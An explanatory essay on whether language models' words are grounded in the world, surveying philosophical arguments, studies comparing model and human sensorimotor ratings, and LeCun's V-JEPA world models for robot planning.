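Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that LLMs capture important aspects of meaning without contact with the things they write about. On their view, a concept's meaning comes from how it relates to other concepts. Part of understanding "bachelor", for example, is inferring that a bachelor is unmarried. If a model's internal states relate to one another as human concepts do, they argue, those states have some of the same meaning.

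This view is most convincing for words like "and" and "or". Someone who knows what follows from "P and Q", and what "P and Q" follows from, knows what "and" means. The view is also attractive for abstract words, because it is hard to say what a person would have to see or touch to learn them. Such words are common. Trott, in *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)*, cites an estimate that a five-word utterance has a 73% chance of including a word as abstract as "idea".

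The relations between words are less able to determine what concrete words refer to. Suppose we know that four unfamiliar words name the points of the compass, and we know which points are next to each other. Any of the four words could mean "north", and the others could run clockwise or anticlockwise from it, so eight translations fit equally well. If we didn't know that the words were about the compass, they could also name the four seasons. Learning that the sun rises in one of these directions would help only if we knew what "sun" and "rises" meant.

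A full language has far more relations than this, and they rule out many more translations. There is good evidence that models trained on text arrange colour words much as people arrange the colours themselves. But Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that it is easy to find some mapping between two sets of things, so the existence of a mapping cannot by itself make a word refer. Something else must explain why a model's states are about colours rather than another set of things with the same structure.

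Piantadosi and Hill could accept this and reply that reference is only one part of meaning. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) likewise separates whether a model's states connect to things in the world from how those states relate to one another, and a model might do well on one and badly on the other.

### Causes and functions

Coelho Mollo and Millière try to supply the missing connection. They call the difficulty the vector grounding problem, because LLMs compute with vectors instead of the symbols that Harnad had in mind. The final version of their paper, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), gives two conditions under which an internal state refers to something:

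- **Information.** The state must carry information about the thing because of a causal connection to it, as smoke carries information about fire.
- **Function.** Evolution, learning or training must have selected the state because it carries that information.

The condition about function explains how a state can be wrong. If evolution kept a frog's fly detector because it helped frogs catch flies, the detector is wrong when it responds to a pellet. Smoke without fire isn't wrong, because smoke isn't supposed to indicate anything.

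An LLM is causally connected to horses through people, who see horses and write about them in the text it is trained on. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that such an indirect connection can be enough to give its words meaning. Most people know of enriched uranium only through others, but they can still talk and think about it.

The main evidence for function comes from training on human ratings. Developers have people rank several answers to the same prompt, train another model to predict the rankings, and use its scores as a reward. They tell the raters to prefer truthful answers, so the training favours internal states that help the model get facts right. When the model writes something false, it fails at something its training selected it to do. More tentatively, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that predicting text alone could be enough in narrow areas. Othello-GPT, a network trained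 only on written records of moves in the board game Othello, developed an internal record of the board because this helped it predict legal moves.

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects that this kind of selection depends on human raters for its connection to the world. A frog that strikes at pellets goes hungry whatever anyone thinks, whereas a chatbot gets its reward when raters approve. If most raters wrongly believed that bats are blind, training would reward the model for agreeing with them. Raters' beliefs about bats usually match the facts, so the training itself doesn't settle whether the model's states have the function of representing bats or of representing what raters believe about bats.

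Training on automatically checked results avoids some of this difficulty, because whether a program passes its tests doesn't depend on what anyone believes. There is a stronger case that models trained this way have states whose function is to represent what a program does, though this training does much less to give meaning to their words about bats.

Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that LLMs understand language or have minds. They think a model's states could represent things the way cells in the brain's visual system represent edges, without understanding what an edge is. So even if they are right, they have answered Harnad's question about symbols but not Searle's about understanding. In a later blog post with the same title as their paper, they add that a model's states might represent features of the world that don't correspond to any human concept.

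### Relying on other speakers

The uranium example draws on an older idea in the philosophy of language. Hilary Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because he belonged to a community in which some people could tell them apart. Tyler Burge extended the idea to thoughts, arguing that people can have a concept partly by deferring to others who know more.

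If people can refer to elms by belonging to a language community, an LLM might be able to as well. But it is hard to say what belonging requires. On a common view, speakers who pick up a word must intend to use it as others do. Training makes a model use words as others do, and users can correct it when it gets one wrong. Anyone who doubts that LLMs have intentions, though, will deny that this amounts to deferring to other speakers. They disagree about whether an LLM counts as a speaker, and giving it a camera would not obviously make it one.

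Putnam had also seen plenty of other trees, whereas an LLM trained only on text has to rely entirely on other people's experience. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that this is a substantial difference from people. Whether it matters depends on whether a mind needs some experience of its own before it can rely on anyone else's.

### Chalmers on thought without senses

In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) examines the claim that a being can think only if it can sense or once could. He considers a "pure thinker", a being that thinks but has never had senses or mental images. The eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna described something close to this, a man created fully formed and floating in the air, who sees and feels nothing but is still aware that he exists. Chalmers starts with a simpler case, a machine without senses that judges that one plus one is two and then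 proves that there are infinitely many primes.

Chalmers argues that we can coherently imagine such a machine, and that what we can coherently imagine is possible unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. He then looks for such a reason. Psychologists have evidence that some concepts, such as "red", are partly sensory. Putnam's arguments suggest that having the concept of water requires some relation to one's surroundings. Other philosophers hold that some thinking depends on the body. Each view is plausible for some thoughts, but it would rule out the arithmetic machine only if it were true of all thoughts. Chalmers finds little evidence for any view in this stronger form.

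The weakest step in the argument is the inference that the machine is possible because we can imagine it. We may be able to imagine it only because we leave out details that would turn out to require senses. Chalmers allows that science could reveal that all thinking has a hidden feature that depends on the senses, but he thinks a machine that lacked this feature and otherwise met our criteria for thinking would be on a par with a human thinker.

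Chalmers's conclusion allows that a machine without senses might be able to think about numbers but not about redness or horses. His argument is about whether a thinker without senses could exist, not how one could come about. He thinks it very likely that a human born without any senses, including those of the body, would never develop the ability to think. He argues only that a lack of senses doesn't show that LLMs can't think.

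Trott describes studies in which people blind from birth judged the similarity of colours much as sighted people do, which suggests that even sensory concepts may need less direct experience than one might expect. But the blind participants have other senses and a lifetime of experience with objects, so they are not "pure thinkers", which would have no senses at all.

### Is borrowed grounding enough?

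Floridi, Jia and Tohmé argue in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) that LLMs avoid the grounding problem rather than solve it. People have already connected their words to the world by perceiving it, acting in it and holding one another responsible for what they say. Their writing carries traces of those connections. LLMs can use these traces to produce sentences that are usually true without connecting words to the world themselves.

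They set this out with category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes systems as objects and arrows between them. One route leads from a person's situation h, through reliable texts, to a set of statements P_human(h) that an ideally careful reader could draw from those texts. The other route goes through an LLM's output, which a person then interprets, to a set of statements P_AI(h). The LLM succeeds if

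P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

which means that it produces nothing the texts don't support. Air Canada's chatbot failed this test when it described a refund policy that the airline didn't have. A chatbot at the payments company Klarna also failed when it answered a question about programming. Its answer was correct, but the company's own documents, which were the relevant texts, did not support it.

The formula therefore measures whether a model stays within its sources, and a model could pass or fail whether or not its words have meaning. The claim about grounding depends on another arrow, which runs directly from people to the world and stands for experience. The LLM's route has no such arrow, but the diagram cannot show that meaning requires direct experience of the world.

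Conversation alone seems unable to distinguish borrowed grounding from real grounding, and Cojocariu argues that no test within language could separate grounding from a sufficiently good command of language. Another test is whether a system notices changes that nobody has written about, but this measures current access to the facts rather than meaning. If a bakery closes overnight, people on the street will see this the next morning, while a model trained only on text will continue to recommend it. People in another city will also continue to recommend it, and nobody concludes that their word "bakery" is meaningless.

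Floridi and colleagues accept that people can learn about Paris from documents or from others. They therefore have to explain why the same kind of learning gives an LLM nothing of its own, and they offer two reasons. First, people's use of language rests on bodily experience. People and LLMs do differ in this way, but Chalmers disputes that thought requires such experience. Second, a person who makes a claim can be asked to justify it and is responsible for it. However, a two-year-old who says "dog" is referring to a dog long before anyone can reasonably demand a justification. Responsibility matters a great deal for whether we should trust a speaker, but it seems a poor test of whether the speaker's words refer to anything.

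Cojocariu's position is more consistent in this respect because it treats grounding as entirely a matter of experience. A child meets cats before learning the word "cat" and attaches the word to a pattern built from those encounters, whereas an LLM has only the word. On this view, even a model that used "cat" perfectly would lack grounding. The drawback is that a lack of grounding then no longer explains any failure we could observe.

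### When models see and act

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that giving a model images as well as words is not enough for reference. They imagine an implant that records everything people see, hear, feel and do over a lifetime, and a network trained to predict the next few seconds of such recordings. The network would link its word for "football" to the sight of a ball and the movement of a kick, but it would have learned only from recordings, just as an LLM learns only from text. They judge reference by whether success in training depended on how the world is. The table shows what their account implies for several systems.

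| System | What it learned from | Do its words refer to things? |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Matching images to captions | No, because its training gave it no function of getting the world right |
| Chatbot | Text, then human ratings that reward truthfulness | Yes |
| SayCan, an LLM that plans a robot's steps | Text only, since the robot's successes and failures never change the LLM | Not because of the robot |
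| Agent in a virtual world | Reading that an object is "a dax", then rewards for following instructions such as picking up the dax | Yes, to virtual objects |

Treating CLIP and the chatbot differently is hard to defend. CLIP learns from captions, and people usually write "dog" under a photograph because it shows a dog. A chatbot's training rewards it for answers that people rate as true. In both cases, people responding to the world set the standard. If human ratings can give a model's states the function of representing facts, it seems captions could too.

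The agent is a clearer case, because its reward depends on which object it picks up. In their blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière extend this argument to recent vision-language-action models. Training selects some of these models' internal states because they help choose movements with the right results. On this account, a body can contribute to meaning only if the model learns from what the body does.

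Bender and Koller's argument does not apply to a model that can see and act, since it was about systems trained only on the form of language. Harnad's is much weaker against such a model, because a model that connects "horse" to what its camera detects has roughly what he asked for. Searle's is unaffected. As *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) explains, a camera in the Chinese room would supply "just more Chinese", because Searle would receive its signals as further symbols to look up. The Chinese room is therefore a poor argument for giving machines bodies, since if it works at all, it works equally well against robots.

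Floridi and colleagues also think their argument still holds. They cite an experiment in which networks learned to use a matching scene to predict a word, and predicted less accurately when researchers disabled the components that carried information from the scene to the prediction. They reply that the networks connect words to image data, which is another representation, and not to the world. They say the same of robots, which process sensor data.

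But when a person looks at a horse, the brain also receives only electrical signals from the eyes, and it has to learn what they indicate. If processing signals rules out grounding, then human words aren't grounded either. Floridi and colleagues reply that people have experiential access to the world, while machines have only representations of it. On their view, whether a robot's words are grounded depends on whether it is conscious, and its skill at finding and handling horses would not show that it is.

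## What language models know about sight, touch and movement

Whichever theory of meaning is right, we can measure how much a model knows about what things look, feel and smell like, and which parts of the body people use with them. A model that has only read about roses may still know that people smell them more than they kick them. Researchers usually have the model rate words, then compare its ratings with people's.

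### Measuring knowledge of experience

*Words that make SENSE* (2026) explains that the Lancaster sensorimotor norms are average ratings of 39,707 English words by 3,500 people. Participants rated from 0 to 5 how strongly they experience each word through each of six senses and through actions with each of five parts of the body. The senses are the usual five and interoception, which detects states inside the body such as hunger. The body parts are the hand and arm, the foot and leg, the mouth and throat, the torso, and the rest of the head.

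A common way to compare two sets of ratings is the Spearman correlation, which depends only on the order of the words. If no two words are tied, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of words and d is the difference between a word's places in the two orders. Suppose people rank five words by smell as coffee, rose, soap, brick and justice, and a model puts rose before coffee but otherwise agrees. Two words are one place out, so ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. The reverse order would give −1. A model that rated every word a point too high would still get 1, because it would know which things smell more than others.

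### From emotion to movement

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared how four models and people rated about 4,442 words. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 learned from text, while GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro also learned from images. Besides the Lancaster norms, the study used the Glasgow norms, from 829 people, for seven "non-sensorimotor" features, which don't name a sense or body part. These include how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine something is.

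The models received nearly the same instructions as the human raters. At first the models replied that they had no body and could not experience anything, so Xu and colleagues asked instead to what extent human beings experience each word. The test therefore measures a model's knowledge of human experience, and a model could do well without any experience of its own.

The models' ratings correlated with average human ratings at above 0.5 for most non-sensorimotor features, and generally less strongly for the senses and movement. GPT-4's correlations were 0.93 for pleasantness and 0.91 for ease of imagining, compared with 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for the hand and arm. The two groups overlap, however. GPT-4's correlation for excitement, a non-sensorimotor feature, was only 0.64.

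People also disagree with one another, and more about some features than others, so the researchers checked whether each model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed among themselves. The table counts the features for which they found no evidence that the model agreed less.

| Model | Non-sensorimotor (of 7) | Sensory (of 6) | Motor (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
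| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4's ratings for vision, touch, and the hand and arm agreed with individual people's ratings better than those people's ratings agreed with one another. This standard is fairly easy to meet, because one person's ratings include quirks and careless answers, so a model that gave roughly the average opinion would do better than most individuals. The other three models still did not meet it on any sensory or motor feature.

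A third comparison combined the features. Pasta and roses both smell strongly, but pasta is more like noodles when we also consider taste and appearance. Xu and colleagues calculated how far apart each pair of words was on all the features in a group, and correlated the models' distances with people's. For OpenAI's two models, the correlation was only about 0.02 lower for the senses than for non-sensorimotor features, but about 0.21 lower for movement. For Google's models, it was more than 0.2 lower for both. All four models did poorly on movement, but their knowledge of the senses varied widely.

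Xu and colleagues suggest that people may rarely describe movements in writing, or that knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body. The test may also have contributed, because the human raters saw pictures of the five body parts while the models received descriptions in words. *Psycholinguistic Word Features* (2025) left these ratings out of its comparison for that reason. Wording seems to matter too, since GPT-4 had a 0.88 correlation with people on a related set of ratings about grasping.

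A later experiment suggests that models can contain more information about the senses and movement than their ratings show. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, trained GPT-4o-mini on human ratings of 2,358 words and tested it on 1,572. Before this training, the correlations between its ratings and people's ranged from −0.08 for vision to 0.51 for the hand and arm. Afterwards, seven of the eleven correlations were above 0.8, and the lowest was 0.56, for taste.

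Ratings of some words don't show which body part people use for an unrelated word, so much of that information must already have been in the model, and training taught it to express this as a rating. In another version, the researchers trained the model only on Dutch ratings of the senses, and its ratings of movement in English improved as well. But training on the same kind of knowledge in question-and-answer form helped much less, so the improvement depended heavily on practising the rating task. These results count against the idea that models do badly on movement only because they have no body.

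### Did learning from images help?

Xu and colleagues also tested whether training on images helped. If so, GPT-4 should improve on GPT-3.5 mainly on features connected with vision. In the human ratings, for example, ease of imagining has a correlation of 0.69 with vision, while taste has almost none. Across the 18 features, the strength of the correlation with vision accounted for about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5, and 26% in Gemini's improvement over PaLM 2.

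We would expect this pattern if images helped, but the study cannot separate the effect of images from everything else that changed between the models. The researchers acknowledge that OpenAI and Google have not published enough about their training to allow this. Larger models or better training text might also lead to the most improvement on features connected with vision.

Other results make the explanation less convincing. Xu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3, which takes only text, did about as well as GPT-4. GPT-4o-mini can take images, yet before Wu and colleagues trained it, its ratings for vision were the worst of its eleven sets of ratings.

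*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) better compares the effects of model size and visual training because it tests several models from the same families. People rated 751 nouns from 1 to 7 on 14 features, including colour, touch, emotion and time. The table shows correlations between the models' average ratings and people's, this time using the ratings' values as well as their order.

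| Model | Takes images | Senses | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | −0.16 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | No | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3 4B | No | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | No | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | Yes | 0.19 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | Yes | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Yes | 0.87 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | 0.88 | 0.12 |

The larger Llama model rated sensory features far better than the smaller one, though it was trained without images, and the Qwen models that take images did worse than text-only versions of the same size. Images may still help when other things are equal, but models evidently do not need them to rate sensory features well. Size did not improve the movement scores, but the test has only one movement question, called "self-motion", so these scores depend heavily on how a model interprets that phrase.

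### Rating a word or saying what comes to mind

In their main experiments, Chlapanis and colleagues tested models on abstract words, such as "justice", and let them choose what to mention. They asked 21 models for four properties or associations of each of 293 nouns. The example in the instructions was "sympathy", with the answers "hug", "friends", "joy" and "sun". "Hug" counts as sensorimotor, "friends" as social, "joy" as an internal state and "sun" as a verbal association. The researchers calculated each category's share of the answers for every noun, then measured how closely each model's shares followed people's across the nouns.

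No model's average correlation with people exceeded about 0.37, whereas the estimated correlation between two groups of people was 0.97. The models gave more verbal associations than people did and mentioned emotions and other internal states less often. They mentioned sensorimotor properties about as often as people did, but for different words. The models resembled one another more than they resembled people. Larger models did no better, and Qwen3 8B scored higher than Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4.

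The human answers came from a study of German nouns, and the models received English translations, which could account for some of the difference. But a second experiment, based on a different study with 236 abstract words, had a similar result. The best models reached 0.33 to 0.36, compared with 0.91 for people. On concrete words, correlations ranged from 0.29 to 0.53.

The same models did much better when they rated words. Larger models gave better ratings, and those of the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had an average correlation of 0.76 with people's ratings across the 14 features. Chlapanis and colleagues estimate the human ceiling at 0.89 in the main text and 0.78 in an appendix, so it is unclear how close the model came to human performance, though it almost reached the lower estimate.

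A rating question names the feature, so the model only has to judge how strongly it applies, whereas listing properties requires the model to choose a few from everything it knows. For "justice", a person might think of the anger they felt at an unfair teacher, while a model might list "law", "fairness", "equality" and "court". Both could still agree, if asked to rate it, that justice has a lot to do with emotion. Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that models have the relevant knowledge but don't draw on it as people do.

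*Conceptual coherence for concrete categories* discusses a related experiment with tools, reptiles and amphibians. People's answers to different tasks reflected much the same underlying concepts, while a model's answers depended more on the task. If this is true of models generally, we could infer little about a model's answers on a listing task from its success on a rating task.

Other causes are possible. Training to follow instructions may encourage models to give answers that sound like definitions. The human ceiling also comes from comparing groups of people with different memories, while each model answered ten times. Having one small model answer 100 times raised the correlation only from 0.31 to 0.32, but repeated answers from one model may never vary as much as answers from many people.

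Chlapanis and colleagues expect that more scale and text will not close the gap. Their results support the prediction about scale. But the models that take images did no better at listing properties, so there is no sign that adding images would close the gap either.

They also searched inside two Gemma models for patterns of activity that followed the human ratings. For most features, the best pattern had a correlation of 0.6 to 0.8 with the ratings. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because they picked the best of many patterns using the same ratings. Strengthening a pattern linked to social life raised the share of social properties in one model's lists by 14.7 percentage points, which is better evidence than a correlation that the pattern affects what the model writes.

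### Colours and directions learned from text

Models trained on text look more capable in tests of how concepts relate to one another. Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, compared models' internal states for colour words with a standard colour map, on which the distance between two colours reflects how different they look to people. The arrangement of colours in the models corresponded significantly to the map, and more closely in larger models. Early models trained on both images and text did no better than models trained on text alone.

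This is surprising because, as *Cabbage Sweeter than Cake?* (2023) points out, people rarely mention obvious colours in writing. Hardly anyone needs to write that a banana is yellow, but people do write about orange sunsets fading to red and which paints to mix for green. The relations between colours may therefore be easier to learn from text than the colours of particular things.

Knowing how the compass words relate to each other doesn't determine which direction each word names. But a model that has learned these relations should need only a few examples to work out the rest. Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tested this with small grids of 0s in which the position of a single 1 showed a direction. They gave GPT-3 examples of some directions, such as north and east, and tested it on others, such as south and west. For colours, they used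 the three numbers that specify a colour on a screen, and showed the model mainly reds before testing it on blues.

The model might have memorised such grids and numbers from the web. To rule this out, Patel and Pavlick also rotated each domain, so that the grid for east might be labelled "north". A model that uses the relations should then label the grid for west "south". They also assigned labels at random, which destroys the relations. The table shows the percentage of GPT-3's first answers that were right for concepts missing from its examples.

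| Concepts | Guessing | True labels | Rotated labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, right, up, down, top, bottom | 16 | 28 | 27 | 13 |
| Compass directions | 13 | 30 | 29 | 8 |
| Colours | 0 | 23 | 21 | 11 |

Rotation hardly affected the scores, which is good evidence that the model used relations it had learned from text. The scores were modest, and the marking was lenient, since "red" counted as correct for "deep tuscan red". Accepting any of the model's three most probable answers raised accuracy with the true labels to 64%, 60% and 34%. The much smaller GPT-2 did little or no better than guessing on directions.

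Similar structure appears across a much wider range of concepts. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a comparison of 12 language models trained only on text with 14 models trained only on images. A linear mapping, which multiplies a vector by a fixed grid of numbers, could translate between the two kinds of model quite precisely, and the match improved as the language models grew. This makes sense if both kinds of data reflect the same world. Cats look more like dogs than like lorries in photographs, and what people write about cats is also more like what they write about dogs. As with the compass words, someone still has to supply a few matching pairs to fit the mapping.

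People blind from birth think about colours much as sighted people do. Touch can reveal that a banana is curved but not that it is yellow, so blind people must learn most of what they know about colour from others, though they may understand it partly by analogy with qualities they do experience, such as pitch or warmth.

People learn from far less language than language models do. According to Xu and colleagues, GPT-3's training text would take a person about 20,000 years to read. Sensory experience may therefore make learning from language much more efficient, even where a model could eventually learn the same thing from enough text.

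### Picturing what a sentence describes

According to the embodied-simulation hypothesis, people understand a sentence partly by reactivating the brain systems they would use to perceive or take part in what it describes. Much of the evidence comes from experiments in which people read a sentence such as "He hammered the nail into the wall", see a picture of a nail, and say whether the sentence mentioned that object. They answer faster when the nail is horizontal, as the sentence implies, even though the nail's orientation doesn't affect the right answer.

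*Do Multimodal Large Language Models and Humans Ground Language Similarly?* (Jones, Bergen and Trott, 2024) reanalysed data from several such experiments and found that people took about 47 milliseconds longer when the picture didn't match. This shows that readers work out the nail's direction, but not that picturing it helps them understand the sentence. They might understand that the nail is horizontal first, and then picture it as a by-product. The evidence also varies between the senses, and *Multimodal Language Models Show Evidence of Embodied Simulation* (Jones and Trott, 2024) notes that there is little for smell.

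Jones and colleagues gave the same materials to models trained to match text with images or sounds, including three versions of CLIP and the related system ImageBind. They measured whether the vector for a sentence was closer to that of the matching picture or recording than to that of a mismatched one. They then replaced the sentence with one that stated the property directly, such as "The nail was horizontal".

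| Property | Example | When implied | When stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | An eagle in the nest or in the sky | Match | Match |
| Colour | Coffee with or without milk | Match in the two largest | Match |
| Orientation | A nail in the wall or in the floor | No clear match | Match in most |
| Apparent size | A bottle nearby or far away | No clear match | No clear match |
| Loudness | A baby crying nearby or down the hall | No clear match | No clear match |

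Most of the models could recognise that a nail was horizontal when the text said so explicitly, but did not infer its direction from the mention of a wall. These failures are weak evidence that language models can't make such inferences, because the test had only 12 sets of items for colour and 24 for orientation. The models are also old and small by current standards.

The match for shape shows that learning which pictures go with which captions can produce an effect that psychologists have taken as a sign of simulation in people. ImageBind's similarity scores predicted some of the variation in people's response times for shape, but they did not fully explain the human effect, because people were still slower on mismatched pictures after Jones and colleagues controlled for the scores. People may therefore be doing something the models are not.

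That would not make the models worse at understanding sentences, since a model could wait until the question comes up before working out that the nail is horizontal, and always be right. Jones and Trott also point out that the human participants knew the nail's direction didn't matter for their task, while nobody could tell the models what to ignore. The study therefore compares how people and models process a sentence, not how well they understand it.

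Lists of properties also have no single right answer. "Law" and "fairness" are both reasonable properties to list for justice, and a judge and a child would probably list different ones. Ratings are closer to having right answers, since a model that rates kicking as something people do with their hands is wrong. But even perfect ratings would show only that a model can identify which part of the body people use, and someone can know that cycling uses the legs without being able to ride a bicycle.

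## Learning how the physical world behaves from video

Yann LeCun thinks that no amount of reading can teach a machine how physical things behave. He won the Turing Award for work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist for about twelve years. In late 2025 he left to found Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (AMI Labs) in Paris. He wants machines to learn about the world largely by watching it, and then use what they learn to plan their actions.

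### The case against text

LeCun told an audience in Seoul in October 2026 that language had turned out to be easy for machines and the real world hard. According to 凤凰网's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he accepts that predicting the next word works very well for programming and mathematics, where sequences are fairly predictable, but says that most information about the real world is much less predictable. As evidence, he pointed out that nobody has built a robot that can do a task without training, or a car that can drive itself everywhere, though a teenager learns to drive in a few hours.

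This shows that robots lag behind chatbots, but not that text is the cause, since a robot also needs good sensors, motors and fast control. The teenager also starts with years of experience moving among solid objects. LeCun would agree, because he thinks language models lack that experience.

LeCun's alternative, which he described in a talk at Brown University, is a world model that an agent could use to plan by trying out actions in imagination (Brown University, 2026). He set out this programme in a 2022 position paper. According to the summary in *VJEPA* (2026), an agent should learn to predict at several levels of detail and over several timescales, without having to reconstruct everything it sees or receive explicit rewards.

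### How much a child sees

LeCun supports his case with an estimate of how much data a child takes in. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If vision supplies about 2 megabytes a second, that makes

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes.

TeamDay's *Yann LeCun on AMI, World Models, and Why LLMs Aren't Enough* reports that a competitive LLM trains on about 30 trillion tokens, or roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, which is nearly all the freely available text on the internet. People upload about that many bytes of video to YouTube every 30 minutes.

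In an earlier interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*), LeCun assumed 20 megabytes a second and a smaller body of text, and estimated that the child receives about fifty times as much data as the text contains. With the newer figures, the two amounts are about equal. The estimate still supports his point that developers are running out of text while video remains plentiful.

The usual objection is that raw video is highly redundant, much more so than text. A child who stares at a bedroom wall for an hour takes in 7.2 gigabytes by this count, and almost all of it is the same. According to notes by Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, LeCun replies that self-supervised learning needs redundancy. It hides part of the data and predicts it from the rest, which works only if the parts are related. He is right about that, but the objection to comparing bytes still holds, because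 a model learns little more from a thousand nearly identical frames than from one, just as the image networks described earlier gained little from more pictures of familiar combinations.

People who are blind from birth also pose a problem for the estimate. They receive none of this visual data, yet by touching and moving things they learn that cups fall and that hands don't pass through tables. This suggests that the kind of experience matters more than the number of bytes.

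### Predicting an encoding instead of pixels

A model could learn from video by predicting every pixel of the part it cannot see. LeCun objects that much of this effort goes into details nobody could predict, such as the exact position of each leaf on a tree. His joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) instead predicts an encoding of the hidden part, meaning a set of vectors that a network computes from it. A first video version, V-JEPA, appeared in *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video* (2024). Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, describe a larger one, which LeCun worked on at Meta. Training has four steps:

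1. A program divides a video clip into small patches and removes some of them.
2. An encoder turns the remaining patches into vectors.
3. A predictor takes these vectors, along with the locations of the missing patches, and predicts the vectors for what is missing.
4. A second encoder processes the complete clip. Training compares its vectors for the missing patches with the predicted ones, and adjusts the first encoder and the predictor to reduce the difference.

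The loss is

L = ‖P(Δ, E_θ(x)) − sg(E_θ̄(y))‖₁

where x is the clip with patches missing, y is the complete clip, and Δ marks where the missing patches were. E is the encoder and P the predictor. The bars with the small 1 mean that we add up the absolute differences, so a prediction of (3, 3) for a target of (2, 5) has a loss of 1 + 2 = 3.

If the encoder gave the same vector for every patch of every video, the predictor would always be right and this loss would be zero, but the model would have learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse. V-JEPA 2 has two precautions against it. The symbol sg, for "stop gradient", means that training treats the target as fixed, so it cannot reduce the loss by moving the target towards the prediction. The second encoder's parameters θ̄ are a running average of the first encoder's parameters θ, so the target changes only slowly. A constant encoding would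 still have zero loss, but in practice training with these precautions usually avoids it. The other standard method, according to *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026), adds a penalty to the loss that grows when the encodings vary too little from one input to another, or when their numbers duplicate one another.

Suppose a ball reaches a fork and is equally likely to roll left or right. A model trained to predict a single image with the least squared error per pixel does best by drawing a half-faded ball on each side. Predicting encodings instead of pixels can help because an encoder can leave out unpredictable details. But the encoding should still include which way the ball went, and a JEPA predictor that gives a single answer has no good way to express "left or right". Diffusion models largely avoid the blur by generating one possible outcome at a time. *VJEPA* proposes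 a JEPA that predicts probabilities, though *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) notes that only theory and toy experiments support it so far.

Learning from pixels also seems more useful than LeCun's argument implies. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), at Apple, first trained an encoder to predict pixels, then froze it and trained a second network to predict the frozen encoder's vectors. The second network can't match these targets by collapsing to a constant output, because they vary across inputs and stay fixed during training. When the second network was used as the encoder for a robot's world model, the robot succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 66% for V-JEPA 2 at a similar size. Predicting encodings may still be the right final step, but learning a good encoding can evidently start with predicting pixels.

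### From watching to moving a robot arm

V-JEPA 2 learned from more than a million hours of internet video, which shows what tends to happen next but not what would happen if a robot moved its arm to the left. Assran and colleagues therefore froze the encoder and trained a new predictor, V-JEPA 2-AC, on just under 62 hours of recordings of people remotely operating a robot arm. Each action is a list of seven numbers, three for the change in the hand's position, three for its rotation and one for the gripper. The recordings included failed attempts, and nobody labelled the tasks or rewarded success.

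To give the robot a task, a person supplies a photograph of the desired result. The planner then looks for the actions a₁, …, a_T that minimise

‖P(a₁, …, a_T; s, z) − z_g‖₁

where z encodes the current camera image, s is the position of the arm, and z_g encodes the photograph. It samples many possible actions at random, keeps those whose predicted results are nearest the goal, samples new ones close to them, and repeats. The arm makes only the first move of the best plan. The camera then takes a new image and the search starts again, so the robot can correct for a bad prediction.

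Assran and colleagues tested this on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, running each task ten times in each laboratory. They compared it with Octo, a vision-language-action model they had trained further to imitate the same kind of recordings.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
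| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% |

These are good results for so little robot data, but people helped the robot by trying several camera positions until they found one that worked well. For picking and placing, they also supplied photographs of two intermediate stages, one with the object in the gripper and one with it near its destination. The robot grasped the box in only 25% of trials but picked it up and placed it in 65%, which is odd because placing a box requires grasping it first. The rates probably depend a good deal on the details of each set-up.

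The team also planned with Cosmos, a video generator from Nvidia that they had adapted to predict the effects of actions. It took four minutes to choose each action, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2-AC, and never completed a pick-and-place task. Because Cosmos was slower, its search tested only a tenth as many actions per round as V-JEPA 2-AC's. The comparison is therefore good evidence that generating video is a slow way to plan, but weaker evidence that Cosmos makes worse predictions.

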